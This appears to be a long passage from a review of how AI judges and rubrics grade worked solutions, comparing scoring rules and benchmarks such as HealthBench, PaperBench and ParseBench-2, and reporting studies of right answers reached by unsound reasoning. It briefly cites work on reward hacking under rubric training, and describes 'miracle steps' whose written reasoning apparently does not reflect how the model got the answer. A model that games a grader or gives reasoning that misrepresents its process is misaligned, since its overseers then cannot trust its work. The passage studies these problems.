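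When a judge chooses among several solutions, it should give priority to how the errors affect the answer if the chosen solution will be used as it stands, and to how easily they can be fixed if a person or a model will repair it.

Severity is harder to decide when the grades are used to train a model. False beliefs deserve a heavy penalty, because training that rewards them could spread them to other problems. Slips matter too, because a model that makes them often will often be wrong.

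Gull and colleagues had three experts classify 137 wrong engineering answers from four models. For each answer, the experts went down a list of six categories, from hallucination to calculation error, and chose the first that applied. They agreed very closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.912 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Calculation errors made up the majority for GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 4 26B and Claude Sonnet 5. They were also the largest category for gpt-oss-20b, the weakest of the four, which made the most conceptual errors.

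Calculation came last on the list, so an answer with both a wrong formula and a calculation error counted only as a wrong formula. The number of answers with calculation errors is therefore probably higher than the count.

Conceptual errors, which here include hallucinations, wrong setups and wrong formulas, were rarer on easy problems than on intermediate and advanced ones. They also seem to need a different remedy from calculation slips. When Gull and colleagues gave three models the governing equations, only gpt-oss-20b clearly improved, by 6.8 percentage points, and part of that gain came from leaving fewer answers blank. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B, whose wrong answers were mostly calculation slips, improved most when allowed to reason longer.

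A solution can reach a wrong answer and still contain a good deal of correct work. In the study, solutions with wrong answers from the four lowest-scoring models contained 46 to 59 per cent of the correct intermediate values, and coincidence would account for at most 17.5 per cent. These were exam-style problems with computable answers. Proofs usually contain less arithmetic, so their mix of errors could be quite different.

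### Whether AI judges can tell severities apart

An AI judge can find the right error and still misjudge how serious it is. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied a five-part proof question from an undergraduate computer science course. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and an AI judge independently graded the same 30 submissions. The AI judge used OpenAI's o3-mini, which is now an old model. For each part, the graders each picked one item from a list describing degrees of correctness. The table shows how often they picked the same item.

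| Part | The two assistants | Graduate assistant and AI judge | Undergraduate assistant and AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| B | 100% | 73% | 73% |
| C | 73% | 63% | 63% |
| D | 70% | 67% | 47% |
| E | 93% | 33% | 33% |

When the two assistants disagreed, one had often missed an error. When the AI judge disagreed with an assistant, it had often identified the mistake correctly but picked a harsher item. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course didn't require, and sometimes for taking a different approach from the instructor's. The assistants knew the course's conventions, which may be why they disagreed less about how serious an error was.

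Mahinpei and colleagues link the low agreement on later parts to their dependence on earlier ones, which forces the grader to decide how far to forgive an earlier error. That is plausible, but the figures support it only weakly. Agreement with the graduate assistant was slightly higher on D than on C, and the assistants often disagreed with each other on both. The large drop came on E, and one question isn't enough to tell whether E's position or its content was responsible.

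Newer models also lean towards the more serious diagnosis. Cohn and colleagues had three 2026 models use their codebook to classify the same 100 moments from tutoring sessions that the two researchers had classified. After discussing their disagreements, the researchers labelled six of the moments procedural slips. Of the models' 18 judgments on those six, 11 were "conceptual gap" and 4 were "procedural slip". Six cases are very few, but "conceptual gap" was also the models' most common wrong label for moments in the other categories.

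Each model also left only 9 or 10 of the 100 cases undiagnosed, compared with 21 for the researchers. When one pupil's answer broke off in the middle of a division, all three models still diagnosed a conceptual gap.

A majority vote of several models did no better than the best single model. The models agreed with one another (kappa 0.755 to 0.781) much more than they agreed with the researchers (0.524 to 0.597). If three models share a bias, their agreement will make them look more reliable than they are. However, the researchers' own agreement before discussion was only 0.588, so some of their final labels are open to argument too.

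These mistakes can harm pupils in different ways. Cohn and colleagues interviewed a tutor who worried that pupils would decide they were bad at maths if their slips kept getting the wrong kind of correction. A missed conceptual error can leave the pupil's false belief in place.

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) found a similar tendency in ratings of short factual answers, which are simpler to judge than worked solutions. The scale ran from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for a confident fabrication. Of the scores of 2, 33.5 per cent of those given by AI judges were too high, compared with 13.7 per cent of those given by human raters. Individual AI judges also agreed with each other less than individual people did, with an intraclass correlation of 0.37 against 0.66, where 1 is perfect. Yet when the study ranked 15 models by how strongly their errors tended towards the severe end of the scale, the AI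 judges' ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.89. Averaging over many errors can make AI judges useful for comparing models even if they are unreliable on any one error.

AI judges may overrate the errors they notice while missing many that don't change the answer. Those that Gull and colleagues tested missed most of the misstated rules behind correct answers, so it doesn't follow that AI judges are simply too harsh.

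### An order of questions for rating one error

Gull and colleagues and Cohn and colleagues both had raters go down an ordered list of categories and stop at the first one that fit. This gives each mistake a single label, but the label depends partly on the order of the list. A grader who needs to judge severity should instead answer all of the following questions and record the answers separately.

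1. Is it an error at all? A valid method that differs from the reference solution is not an error, and neither is a skipped step that the course or contest allows.
2. Did the error start here? The grader should redo the step with the solver's earlier value. If the step then comes out right, the error belongs to the earlier step.
3. Does the working show why it happened? A stated false rule, or the same wrong move in several places, points to a conceptual error. Correct use of the same rule elsewhere points to a slip. If the working fits both, the grader should write "unclear" and not assume the worse.
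4. What would repair it? The grader should correct the step and see whether the rest of the plan still works with new numbers or needs a new idea.
5. Did it change the final answer?
6. Could anyone act on the result, and what would happen to them? The direction of the error matters here as well as its size.
7. Which of these answers matters for the purpose of the grade? Only at this point should the grader choose a level of severity.

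If C had written only the plus sign, the answer to question 3 would be "unclear". An exam marker could reasonably call the error a slip, because changing one sign and redoing the arithmetic would fix the solution, but the rigger would still have a cable 2 m too long.

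## Turning a list of errors into a score

Once a grader has found and rated the errors, a scoring rule turns the list into a number. Two graders with identical lists can give very different scores, because one may add up the correct work while the other takes marks off for each error. To compare the rules, we can divide each ladder solution into four steps: choosing a method for the height, working out the height, choosing a method for the cable, and working out the cable. B goes wrong at the 54 in step 2, and C and D go wrong at step 1.

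### Four rules

An answer-only rule ignores everything before the last line:

score = 1 if the final answer is right, 0 if it is wrong

A and D get 1, and B and C get 0.

Additive marking gives credit for each piece of correct work. Suppose each triangle carries a method mark (M) and an accuracy mark for the value (V), each worth 1:

score = M₁ + M₁V₁ + M₂ + M₂V₂

Multiplying V by M makes each accuracy mark depend on its method mark, as in school exam marking. V₂ also needs a rule for solutions with a wrong height. Here a solver earns V₂ with a cable length of 17 m, or with the correct length for a wrong height if only a slip made the height wrong. A conceptual error in the height gets no such follow-through.

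A earns all 4 marks. B loses only V₁ and scores 3. C scores 1, for adding the squares in the second triangle, where adding is correct. D scores 2. It loses both marks for the height but keeps both for the cable, because it uses the right method there and gets the right value. The ban on follow-through doesn't affect D, since its height of 8 m is correct, and the formula doesn't account for how D got that height.

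A first-error rule gives credit for the share of the solution that comes before anything goes wrong. If the first wrong step is number *k* out of *n*:

score = (*k* − 1) / *n*, or 1 if no step is wrong

A gets 4/4, B gets 1/4, and C and D get 0.

The last rule comes from translation, where reviewers often use a framework called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). They mark each error and give it a severity. Kim (2025), in *RUBRIC-MQM*, lists the standard deductions as 0 for a neutral error, 1 for minor, 5 for major and 25 for critical:

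score = −(minor errors + 5 × major errors + 25 × critical errors)

These four levels correspond to Wang and colleagues' scale, which is based on false beliefs and treats a slip as a major error and a false rule as a fatal one. On that reading, B loses 5 points, and C and D lose 25 each.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A and D, then B and C |
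| Additive marks | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | A, B, D, C |
| Share of steps before the first error | 4/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | A, B, then C and D |
| Severity-weighted deductions | 0 | −5 | −25 | −25 | A, B, then C and D |

### What each ordering assumes

Answer-only scoring makes sense only if a right answer is good evidence of a right method, or if the method doesn't matter. The method doesn't matter to a rigger who needs one cable, but it does to a teacher. Convenient numbers like 6 and 10 also make it easier to get the right answer by a wrong method, so the answer is weaker evidence of the method.

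Additive marks assume that parts of a solution have value even if the whole fails. D's lead over C depends entirely on the numbers in the question. If the ladder were 13 m long with its foot 5 m out, D's rule would give the wrong height, and D would lose the accuracy mark for the cable. It would then score 1, the same as C, for showing the same understanding.

The first-error rule gives no credit for anything after the first mistake. The usual reason, given by Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, is that later steps inherit the error, so it is no longer clear what it would mean for one of them to be correct. An early slip therefore lowers the score more than a late one. B gets 1/4 for a bad subtraction at step 2, but would have got 3/4 if its first mistake had been a bad addition at step 4. The score also depends on how the grader divides the solution into steps.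 If B had opened with two correct lines describing the triangles, and the grader had counted them as steps, B would have scored 3/6.

Jia and colleagues themselves prefer a stricter principle, that a chain of reasoning is correct only if every step is. This gives A 1 and the others 0. Both rules come from the same set of labels. The grader takes the solution up to each step in turn and writes 1 if that portion contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. For B the labels are 0, 1, 1, 1. Their average is 3/4, which leaves the 1/4 of the first-error rule, and their maximum is 1, which leaves nothing. For training a model to find errors, Jia and colleagues use a weighted average that lies between the two:

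weight of portion *t* = e^(*p*ₜ/α) / sum of e^(*p*ⱼ/α) over all portions

Here *p* is the model's estimated probability that the portion contains an error. The result is close to the maximum when α is small and close to the plain average when α is large. With α = 1 and labels that are certain (each *p* is 0 or 1), B would get about 0.11. The compromise was needed because a model trained with the plain maximum soon made useful predictions only for the complete solution.

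Averaging over individual steps is much more lenient. If the grader checks only whether each step follows from the one before, B, C and D each have one bad step and score 3/4, the same as under a fixed deduction for each error.

Severity-weighted deductions assume that the weights sensibly reflect how much worse one error is than another. If a slip loses 5 points and a false rule loses 25, five slips lose as many points as one false rule, and a solver with C's method would outscore a careless solver with B's method who made six slips. If the grader calls slips minor, at 1 point each, it takes 25 of them to equal one false rule. The version used at the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) has no critical level, so C and D would lose 5 points each, and B would tie with them unless the grader called its slip minor.

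Scoring by deduction also requires the work to be complete. A blank page contains no errors, so under the formula above it scores 0, the same as A. This rarely matters in translation because the translator has to translate every sentence, and the WMT version deducts 25 points for text that isn't a translation at all. Anyone who uses the weights to grade proofs needs a similar deduction for missing steps.

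Finally, the severity labels have to be right. Kim tested GEMBA-MQM, an AI judge based on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, on 1,000 translated segments with an even split of severities. The judge labelled 64 per cent of the errors major and 19 per cent minor. Because a major error has a weight of 5, many deductions were too large. In a second set, half of the translations were perfect, but the judge labelled none as error-free. Kim suspects that this was partly because the prompt didn't list "no error" as a severity.

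### Limiting the score and limiting the damage

A sum of marks can be generous to a solution with a serious flaw if the rest is in good order. Many schemes therefore add a cap:

score = the smaller of the total and the cap

Ma and colleagues print a marking scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. The scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position, 2 for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row, and 2 for a lemma that rules this out if all the roots are real and distinct. A proof can get at most 6 out of 7 if it doesn't justify the reduction, 5 if the lemma is flawed, and 3 if it stops after the second part.

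Two of these caps have no effect, because a proof that loses the point for the reduction can't get more than 6 anyway, and one that stops after the second part has earned at most 3. Only the cap for the lemma makes a difference. The scheme allows 1 point for a partial proof of the lemma, which would bring an otherwise perfect solution to 6. The cap lowers this to 5 if the proof of the lemma is wrong, while a solution with a sound but unfinished proof can still get 6.

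A cap can also change the scores that additive marking gives for the ladder problem. If any solution that relies on a false rule can score at most 1 out of 4, D drops from 2 to 1 and ties with C, while B keeps its 3.

Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, use a more elaborate cap to grade document parsers, programs that turn pages into text and tables. One score measures how much of the page the parser recovered. A second number limits that score according to the errors:

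cap = 1 − 0.10 × critical errors − 0.05 × major errors − (0.01 × minor errors, up to 0.15)

The cap never goes below 0, and the page gets the lower of the two numbers. A critical error can mislead a reader, as a wrong amount can. A major error leaves a visible gap, and a minor error, such as a typo, doesn't change the meaning. Typos can lower the cap by at most 15 points out of 100, so on a short page two wrong amounts lower it more than any number of typos. Under the plain MQM deductions, 50 minor errors would deduct as many points as two critical ones.

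The cap also depends on length. The first error at each level lowers the cap by the full amount, but on long pages later ones lower it by less. Five wrong numbers bring the cap down to 50 out of 100 on a page of 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), and to 76.7 on a page of 1,200 tokens.

One page shows why averages need such a limit. One parser made up an entire table of percentages and another copied the page correctly, yet an older measure of faithfulness gave both outputs 98.6. ParseBench-2 gives the first 58.7 and the second 100.

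Doulcet and colleagues took the unusual step of deciding how many points to deduct for various kinds of damage before they chose the weights. Their targets were at least 10 points for a critical error, at least 5 for a major one, 1 to 25 for a minor one and none for a harmless change of format. They then damaged correct outputs in 330 ways, and coding agents adjusted the scoring program until the losses came close to the targets. On tables, a measure of agreement with the targets rose from 50.0 for the recovery score alone to 87.8 with the cap. Because they tuned the program on the same kinds of damage, this result shows that a formula can express their priorities, but not that the priorities are right.

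To use the same method on the ladder problem, a scheme writer could decide that B should get 3, C and D no more than 1, and a blank page 0, then look for a rule that produces those scores. ParseBench-2's weights would be a poor choice because they would cap C and D at 90 out of 100. That cap makes sense for a page where one wrong number leaves hundreds of others usable, but not for an argument with four steps.

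A grader can also keep serious failures out of the total. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) describes a scheme with seven weighted parts, in which judges record critical failures separately so that good marks elsewhere can't offset them. The reader sees any critical failure alongside the total, rather than having to infer it from a low score.

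### Charging a flaw once

One mistake can produce several entries in a list of errors. In B, the wrong 54 leads to a wrong height in the second triangle and then a wrong answer for the cable. Wang and colleagues' system gives later steps the severity of the error they build on. If a grader put those labels into the MQM formula, B would lose 15 points for one subtraction error, and C and D would lose 100 each. The formula therefore needs a list of where errors started, like the one Maniparambil and colleagues ask their grader to make.

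ParseBench-2 groups some errors that have a common cause. It penalizes a parser once for using a different decimal convention throughout a table, and it counts three or more errors of the same severity in one column as a single column error. Grouping requires some judgement, because several wrong cells in a column could also be separate misreadings.

In additive marking, follow-through keeps a single error from being penalized twice. B loses one mark for its slip because the marker accepts the wrong height in later steps. If the marker refuses follow-through after a conceptual error, later steps lose marks for that error too, so C loses three of its four marks for one false rule. A scheme writer may want that, but should choose it deliberately. A marker who thinks it too harsh can allow follow-through for all solutions, which raises C's score to 2 and leaves the other scores unchanged.

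### A few levels or many yes-or-no checks

The marks described so far are all or nothing. Many schemes also have a middle level for work that partly meets a requirement. This seems fairer, but it gives graders one more boundary to disagree about.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, compared the two approaches on long research reports written by AI agents. Experts wrote 2,593 requirements for 101 tasks and gave each a weight from −5 to 5, with negative weights for faults. Human annotators and three AI judges then marked each requirement as satisfied (1), partly satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0):

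score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights

They measured agreement between people and AI judges by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each verdict and averages the results. With three possible verdicts, it was between 0.53 and 0.57. When they counted "partly satisfied" as "not satisfied", it rose to between 0.72 and 0.76. They conclude that partial credit for single requirements adds ambiguity and doesn't help tell good reports from bad ones.

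Part of this gain is arithmetic, because merging two verdicts removes every disagreement between them and makes agreement by chance more likely. If all verdicts were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.33 with three verdicts and 0.50 with two. On that rough assumption, the judges covered about 32 per cent of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement with three levels and 46 per cent with two. So two levels still look better, but by less than the headline figure. All three agents scored lower without the middle level, but their order stayed the same.

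Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Like Human Examiners*, found an advantage for three levels. In their system, WIMPE, a model breaks a reference answer into points and gives each a weight of 3, 2 or 1. A judge decides whether a new answer covers each point fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0), and the score is the weighted average. They compared the scores with a ranking of answers from different models. The table shows the correlations on three sets of tasks, where 1 would mean that the scores put the answers in the same order as the ranking.

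| Scoring method | Financial questions | Meeting summaries | Questions on several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted points, three levels | 0.545 | 0.582 | 0.338 |
| Weighted points, two levels | 0.482 | 0.554 | 0.249 |
| One overall score, five levels | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.325 |
| One overall score, two levels | 0.039 | 0.160 | 0.197 |
| Three levels, equal weights | 0.540 | 0.592 | 0.333 |
| Three levels, random weights | 0.526 | 0.546 | 0.328 |

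GPT-4o produced both the scores and the ranking, so these figures measure how consistent one model's judgments were with each other. Comparing the scores with human rankings might give different figures.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. A middle level makes it harder for graders to agree on a single point, but it also carries information about the answer that helps with ranking. Moving to two levels hurt the overall score far more than the weighted points, because a total over many points can still take many values when each point is pass or fail. Fine distinctions in the total are worth keeping, and the proofs that Ma and colleagues' judge chose out of 16 also suggest this.

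The last two rows give little reason to spend a long time on weights. Yu and colleagues describe noticeable drops without the 3-2-1 weights, but equal weights changed the correlation by 0.01 or less in every column and raised it on the meeting summaries. Breaking the answer into points seems to have helped much more than weighting them.

WIMPE also shows that the middle level can give a false statement more credit than an omission. Points that an answer left out usually got 0, while points on which it was vague or wrong often got 0.5. To address this, Yu and colleagues calculate a separate penalty, the weighted share of points that the answer contradicts.

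### Building a graded total from yes-or-no items

These results suggest replacing a half-right item with two items that a grader can answer with yes or no. For example, B's solution is half right on "finds the height". That item can be split into "chooses a correct method for the height", which is a clear yes for B, and "gets the correct height", which is a clear no.

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, took this approach a long way. They asked AI agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch and graded the attempts on 8,316 pass-or-fail items. The items for each paper form a tree. At the top is the replication of the whole paper, below it come the main contributions, and each of these divides further until an expert could check a single item in under 15 minutes. An AI judge marks only the items at the ends of the branches. Every other score is a weighted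 average of the scores directly below it:

score of a parent = sum of (weight × score of each child) / sum of the weights

PaperBench (Starace et al.) grades an agent's replication of a paper partly on whether it wrote the right code and ran it, so that the agent gets credit for progress before its results are right. Checking whether the results match the paper would have been enough to define a successful replication. Items are weighted by how important a contribution is, not by how hard it is to reproduce.

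A tree for the ladder problem could have two branches, the height and the cable, with two items on each: a correct method, and a correct value given any earlier value. With equal weights, A scores 4/4, B and D score 3/4, and C scores 2/4. B and D tie because a weighted average can't make one item depend on another, so D gets credit for its lucky 8. One remedy is to give the method items three times the weight of the value items. B then scores 7/8, D 5/8 and C 4/8. The weights clearly matter when there are only four items, whatever their effect on Yu and colleagues' longer lists.

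Another remedy is to add a condition outside the average. PaperBench, for example, requires an agent to submit a script that reruns its work, and an attempt without one gets 0 on every item about running the code or matching the results.

Each detailed tree took several weeks to write with help from one of the paper's authors, and grading each attempt with a judge based on o3-mini cost about $66. A marking scheme for a school problem would need far fewer items, but someone would still have to decide in advance how to divide the solution.

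### Items that take points away

HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations published by OpenAI, also uses yes-or-no items, but some of them have negative points. Physicians wrote the items for each conversation and gave them between −10 and +10 points. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, set out the rule:

score = points for all items that apply / sum of the positive points, limited to between 0 and 1

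In one of their examples, a user asks about a patient with haemophilia whose joint bleed won't stop and whose blood pressure is falling. The grading items are +10 for telling the user to call for help within the first sentence or two, −10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help, +7 for mentioning fluids and +8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. The answer mentions fluids but gives no dose and never says to call for help. It earns 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, and the negative score is raised to 0.

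The two items together make a three-level scale from two questions that a judge can answer yes or no, although they look like they penalize one flaw twice. An answer that never tells the user to call for help misses the 10-point bonus and loses another 10 points, while one that does so near the end only misses the bonus. With the other items unchanged, an early instruction scores 17/25, a late one 7/25 and a missing one 0.

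Negative items can reward a solution for leaving out faulty reasoning. Suppose the ladder problem keeps its four equally weighted items and gains a fifth that takes off 2 points for a false rule. C falls from 2 to 0 and D from 3 to 1, which puts both well below B. But if D left out the sentence about equal steps and just stated that the height is 8 m, it would score 3 again, a gain of 2 points. Under the additive marks at the start of this section, D would score 2 with or without that sentence.

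*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents summarise clinical evidence, adapts the HealthBench formula and deliberately sets large penalties. An invented citation loses 6 points, while getting both the direction and the size of an effect right earns 5. The developers also ran the items on an empty answer, where none should apply. For 14 of 30 questions, the judge applied the penalty for refusing to answer because it treated the empty answer as a refusal. They reworded that item to require an explicit refusal, and the final set passed the test. The same test is easy to run on any marking scheme, and it would have shown that severity-weighted deductions give a blank page a perfect score.

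*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the negative items around and gives credit when a fault is absent. If *T* is the number of points an answer earned under the original rule, *P* the sum of the positive points and *N* the total size of the penalties, then:

original score = *T* / *P*

new score = (*T* + *N*) / (*P* + *N*)

The answer about haemophilia goes from −3/25 to 7/35, or 0.20. Answers to any one question stay in the same order, except where the lower limit of 0 creates ties. But scores rise, and a blank page on the ladder problem would get 2 out of 6 for containing no false rule. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even when both are called HealthBench.

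The lower limit can also erase the difference between two bad answers. An answer about haemophilia that didn't mention fluids either would earn −10 points, but with the limit it would tie with the answer that earned −3. *OPD Before RL* (2026), which uses HealthBench items to train models, keeps the two apart by letting scores go below 0. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also uses HealthBench, to evaluate trained models with one judgement per item. *Health-SCORE* (2026) condenses items written for particular conversations into 29 general ones that developers can reuse on new questions.

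A percentage from such a list can look more meaningful than it is. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports results on HealthBench Professional, a follow-up that deliberately favours hard conversations. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, and GPT-5.4 scored 59.0. The doctors' score mostly reflects which conversations and items the developers chose, whereas 43.7 in a school exam might suggest that the candidate knew less than half of the material. A total also doesn't show which items failed. Sharma and colleagues treat requirements with a weight of 4 or 5 as mandatory, and they point out that a report scoring 60 per cent might lack something essential or might only need polish.

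### One overall mark

A grader can avoid this arithmetic by reading the solution and giving it one mark. The best argument for such a holistic mark is that the value of a solution often isn't the sum of its parts. In Chen's two-part Olympiad problems, for example, two parts worth 2 points each are worth 7 together. A holistic mark can also account for a method that the scheme writer didn't foresee, or a fault that the scheme doesn't mention.

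Yu and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. When they combined their weighted points with an overall score, the correlation with the ranking rose on seven of ten sets of tasks and fell on three. They also tested a checklist that a model had written from the question, without a reference answer. It did worse than the five-level overall score on all ten sets, so a checklist written this way can be worse than none.

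A good list does better than an overall impression. The weighted points from a reference answer beat the five-level overall score on nine of the ten task sets. The overall scores also bunched together. In one task set, most were 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so the judge hardly used the lower part of the scale.

AI judges can also make mistakes when they weigh several errors at once. Doulcet and colleagues showed Claude Haiku 5.5 pairs of parsed pages and asked which was better. It usually preferred a correct page to a damaged one, but when both contained errors, it chose the page with the more serious error 29 per cent of the time. They used a published prompt without tuning it, so a different prompt might have improved the results.

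For an overall mark, a short scale seems safer. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), people and models scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, and the two groups' scores agreed most closely on the 0 to 5 scale. Scale length may matter less when the judge scores one error at a time against written descriptions. Kim tried scales of 4, 8 and 100 for the severity of single translation errors, and each improved on the original labels in eight of twelve comparisons.

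The strongest reason for keeping a list of errors is that people can check it and later revise the penalties. If a teacher thinks that a false rule should lose fewer points, anyone with the list can recalculate every score in seconds. ParseBench-2 stores errors separately from their penalties for this purpose. If the judge had recorded only an overall mark, such as 5 out of 7, it would have to grade every solution again, and nobody could tell whether the marks changed because of the new penalties or because the judge identified different errors.

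Itemised scores can still be holistic if the items are vague. *ExecRubrics* (2026) warns that items such as "does not overstate certainty" leave so much open that raters may fall back on a general impression. If a scheme for the ladder problem gave a mark for "shows understanding of right triangles", a grader who liked D's correct answer could easily award it.

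## Correct answers reached by unsound reasoning

A scoring rule can penalize D's false rule only if the grader notices it, and the correct final answer makes that less likely. A grader who notices it must still decide how much credit to give a correct answer that has no valid argument behind it.

### How often it happens

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) made an early estimate of how often a model reaches correct answers by unsound reasoning. Their model, Minerva, wrote step-by-step solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of school competition questions. Because a program checked only the final answers, they also read solutions to 100 questions, 20 from each of five difficulty levels. They estimated that 8 per cent of Minerva's correct answers had incorrect or incomplete reasoning. The rate was below 5 per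 cent at the easiest level and 30 per cent at the hardest, though these figures are rough because each level had only 20 questions.

A model given many attempts is more likely to reach a right answer by luck. With 256 attempts per problem, Minerva found the right answer at least once on 84.5 per cent of MATH. On some problems only one attempt was right, and Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that about 30 per cent of those right answers came from unsound reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in later models, where extra attempts raised accuracy but did not close the gap between right answers and sound solutions.

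Greater accuracy doesn't necessarily make the reasoning behind right answers sound. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) used an automatic evaluator to check ten models' solutions to MATH problems. Depending on the model, between 16.5 and 40.6 per cent of right answers had a faulty step. The rate fell as accuracy rose, but levelled off at around 20 per cent. One model answered 31.0 per cent of the questions correctly and another only 18.7 per cent, yet about one in six of each model's right answers had a faulty step. Hand checks of two other models' solutions gave figures close to the evaluator's.

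All of these models are now old, but newer models still reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues found a false step behind about one in six correct answers in physics solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had left out multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder. They also found that 16 of the 99 reference answers they reviewed closely were incorrect or physically impossible, so an answer that matches the reference isn't always right.

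*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports much higher figures for recent models. Experts confirmed an illegitimate shortcut in 45.9 per cent of the maths solutions they labelled and 26.5 per cent of the physics solutions. But the researchers had deliberately filled the sample with suspicious solutions, so these figures do not show how often the models take shortcuts.

Wang, Singh and colleagues counted the fatal defects in a model's solutions to competition problems. The model got 80 per cent of the answers right. Solutions with right answers averaged 0.17 fatal defects, against 2.31 for those with wrong answers, but were four times as common. By a rough calculation, nearly a quarter of all the fatal defects were therefore in solutions that an answer check would pass.

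These rates are not directly comparable because the researchers counted different faults. Lewkowycz and colleagues counted incomplete reasoning, but Yeadon and colleagues did not. Wang, Yang and colleagues counted large jumps but let annotators ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer.

### Six kinds of unsound correct answer

Mang and colleagues sorted the faults in reasoning into types. They trained a small model with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was right, then collected four of its solutions to each of 170 competition and school problems. Four annotators with advanced training in mathematics looked for solutions that reached the right answer by unsound reasoning.

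| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralization | tests *n* = 1, 2 and 3, sees that *n*² + *n* is even, and concludes that it always is | 21 |
| Outcome irrelevance | gets *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |
| Neglected operational preconditions | divides by *x* without checking that *x* isn't 0, and *x* turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Unverified assumptions | assumes that a triangle is equilateral, as the one with the largest area turns out to be | 18 |
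| Numerical coincidence | cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Miracle steps | after confused working, suddenly writes the correct *x* = 1003 | 21 |

D's equal-steps rule works only by numerical coincidence. These types of error differ greatly in severity. One extra line fixes the division by *x*, but a miracle step can't be fixed, because no argument leads to the answer. The unverified assumption could be minor or severe. If the problem is to find the largest triangle, for example, proving that it is equilateral may be most of the solution.

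Two solutions printed in the paper both count as false positives, but the first deserves nearly full marks. The problem applies a three-part move to a point six times: reflect it in the *x*-axis, shift it up by 2, and reflect it in the *y*-axis. The point ends at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The first model worked out that doing the move twice brings any point back to where it was, so the point must have started at (−7, −1). It then made a sign error in an unnecessary final check. The second model mistook the three parts of the move for three whole moves. It undid only two moves instead of six and got the right point only because the pattern repeats every two moves.

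To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83 per cent of the problems with miracle steps and 63 per cent of those with other faults. They suspect the model had memorized many of the answers before this training. If so, the miracle steps are unfaithful as well as unsound, because the answer didn't come from the written reasoning.

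This is suggestive, but 64 guesses is a lot. Random guessing wouldn't explain the result, since 64 different whole numbers from 0 to 999 would include the right answer only 6.4 per cent of the time. But a model that could roughly estimate the answer would do much better. For a problem whose answer was 809, the model's guesses also included 807, 808 and 810. Mang and colleagues accept that the link with memorization is only a correlation.

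They also tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 questions, with one solution per question.

| Model | Right answers | Unsound right answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

These rates are high partly because of how Mang and colleagues chose the questions. The small model had answered each one correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. A bad method can therefore easily give the right answer on these questions. Some of the faults were also fairly minor. On one question, GPT-5 ignored the possibility that a denominator was zero. And o4-mini wrote so little that annotators sometimes struggled to tell whether its method was valid.

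### Testing whether judges notice

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" as a known bias of AI judges, in which a judge ignores faulty steps and looks only at the result. This bias is hard to measure with ordinary solutions because bad reasoning usually gives a wrong answer, so a judge can do well by solving the problem itself and comparing answers.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, a paper first released in June 2026 and later revised, removed that option. They took school-level and competition problems with sound solutions and spoiled the reasoning in four ways while keeping the final answer:

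- removing a fact from the question, so that the solution relies on information nobody gave
- shuffling the steps
- deleting an essential step
- replacing the argument with a circular one, which a model wrote in confident academic language.

This produced 1,001 flawed solutions, with roughly equal numbers of each kind. The researchers called the set VAIR, for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". Nine AI models graded each solution from 0 to 3 and were told to judge only whether the reasoning was valid. Any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw. The researchers also gave a similar task to 195 adults in the United States.

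| Grader | Flawed solutions graded below 3 |
|---|---|
| o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% |
| People | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |

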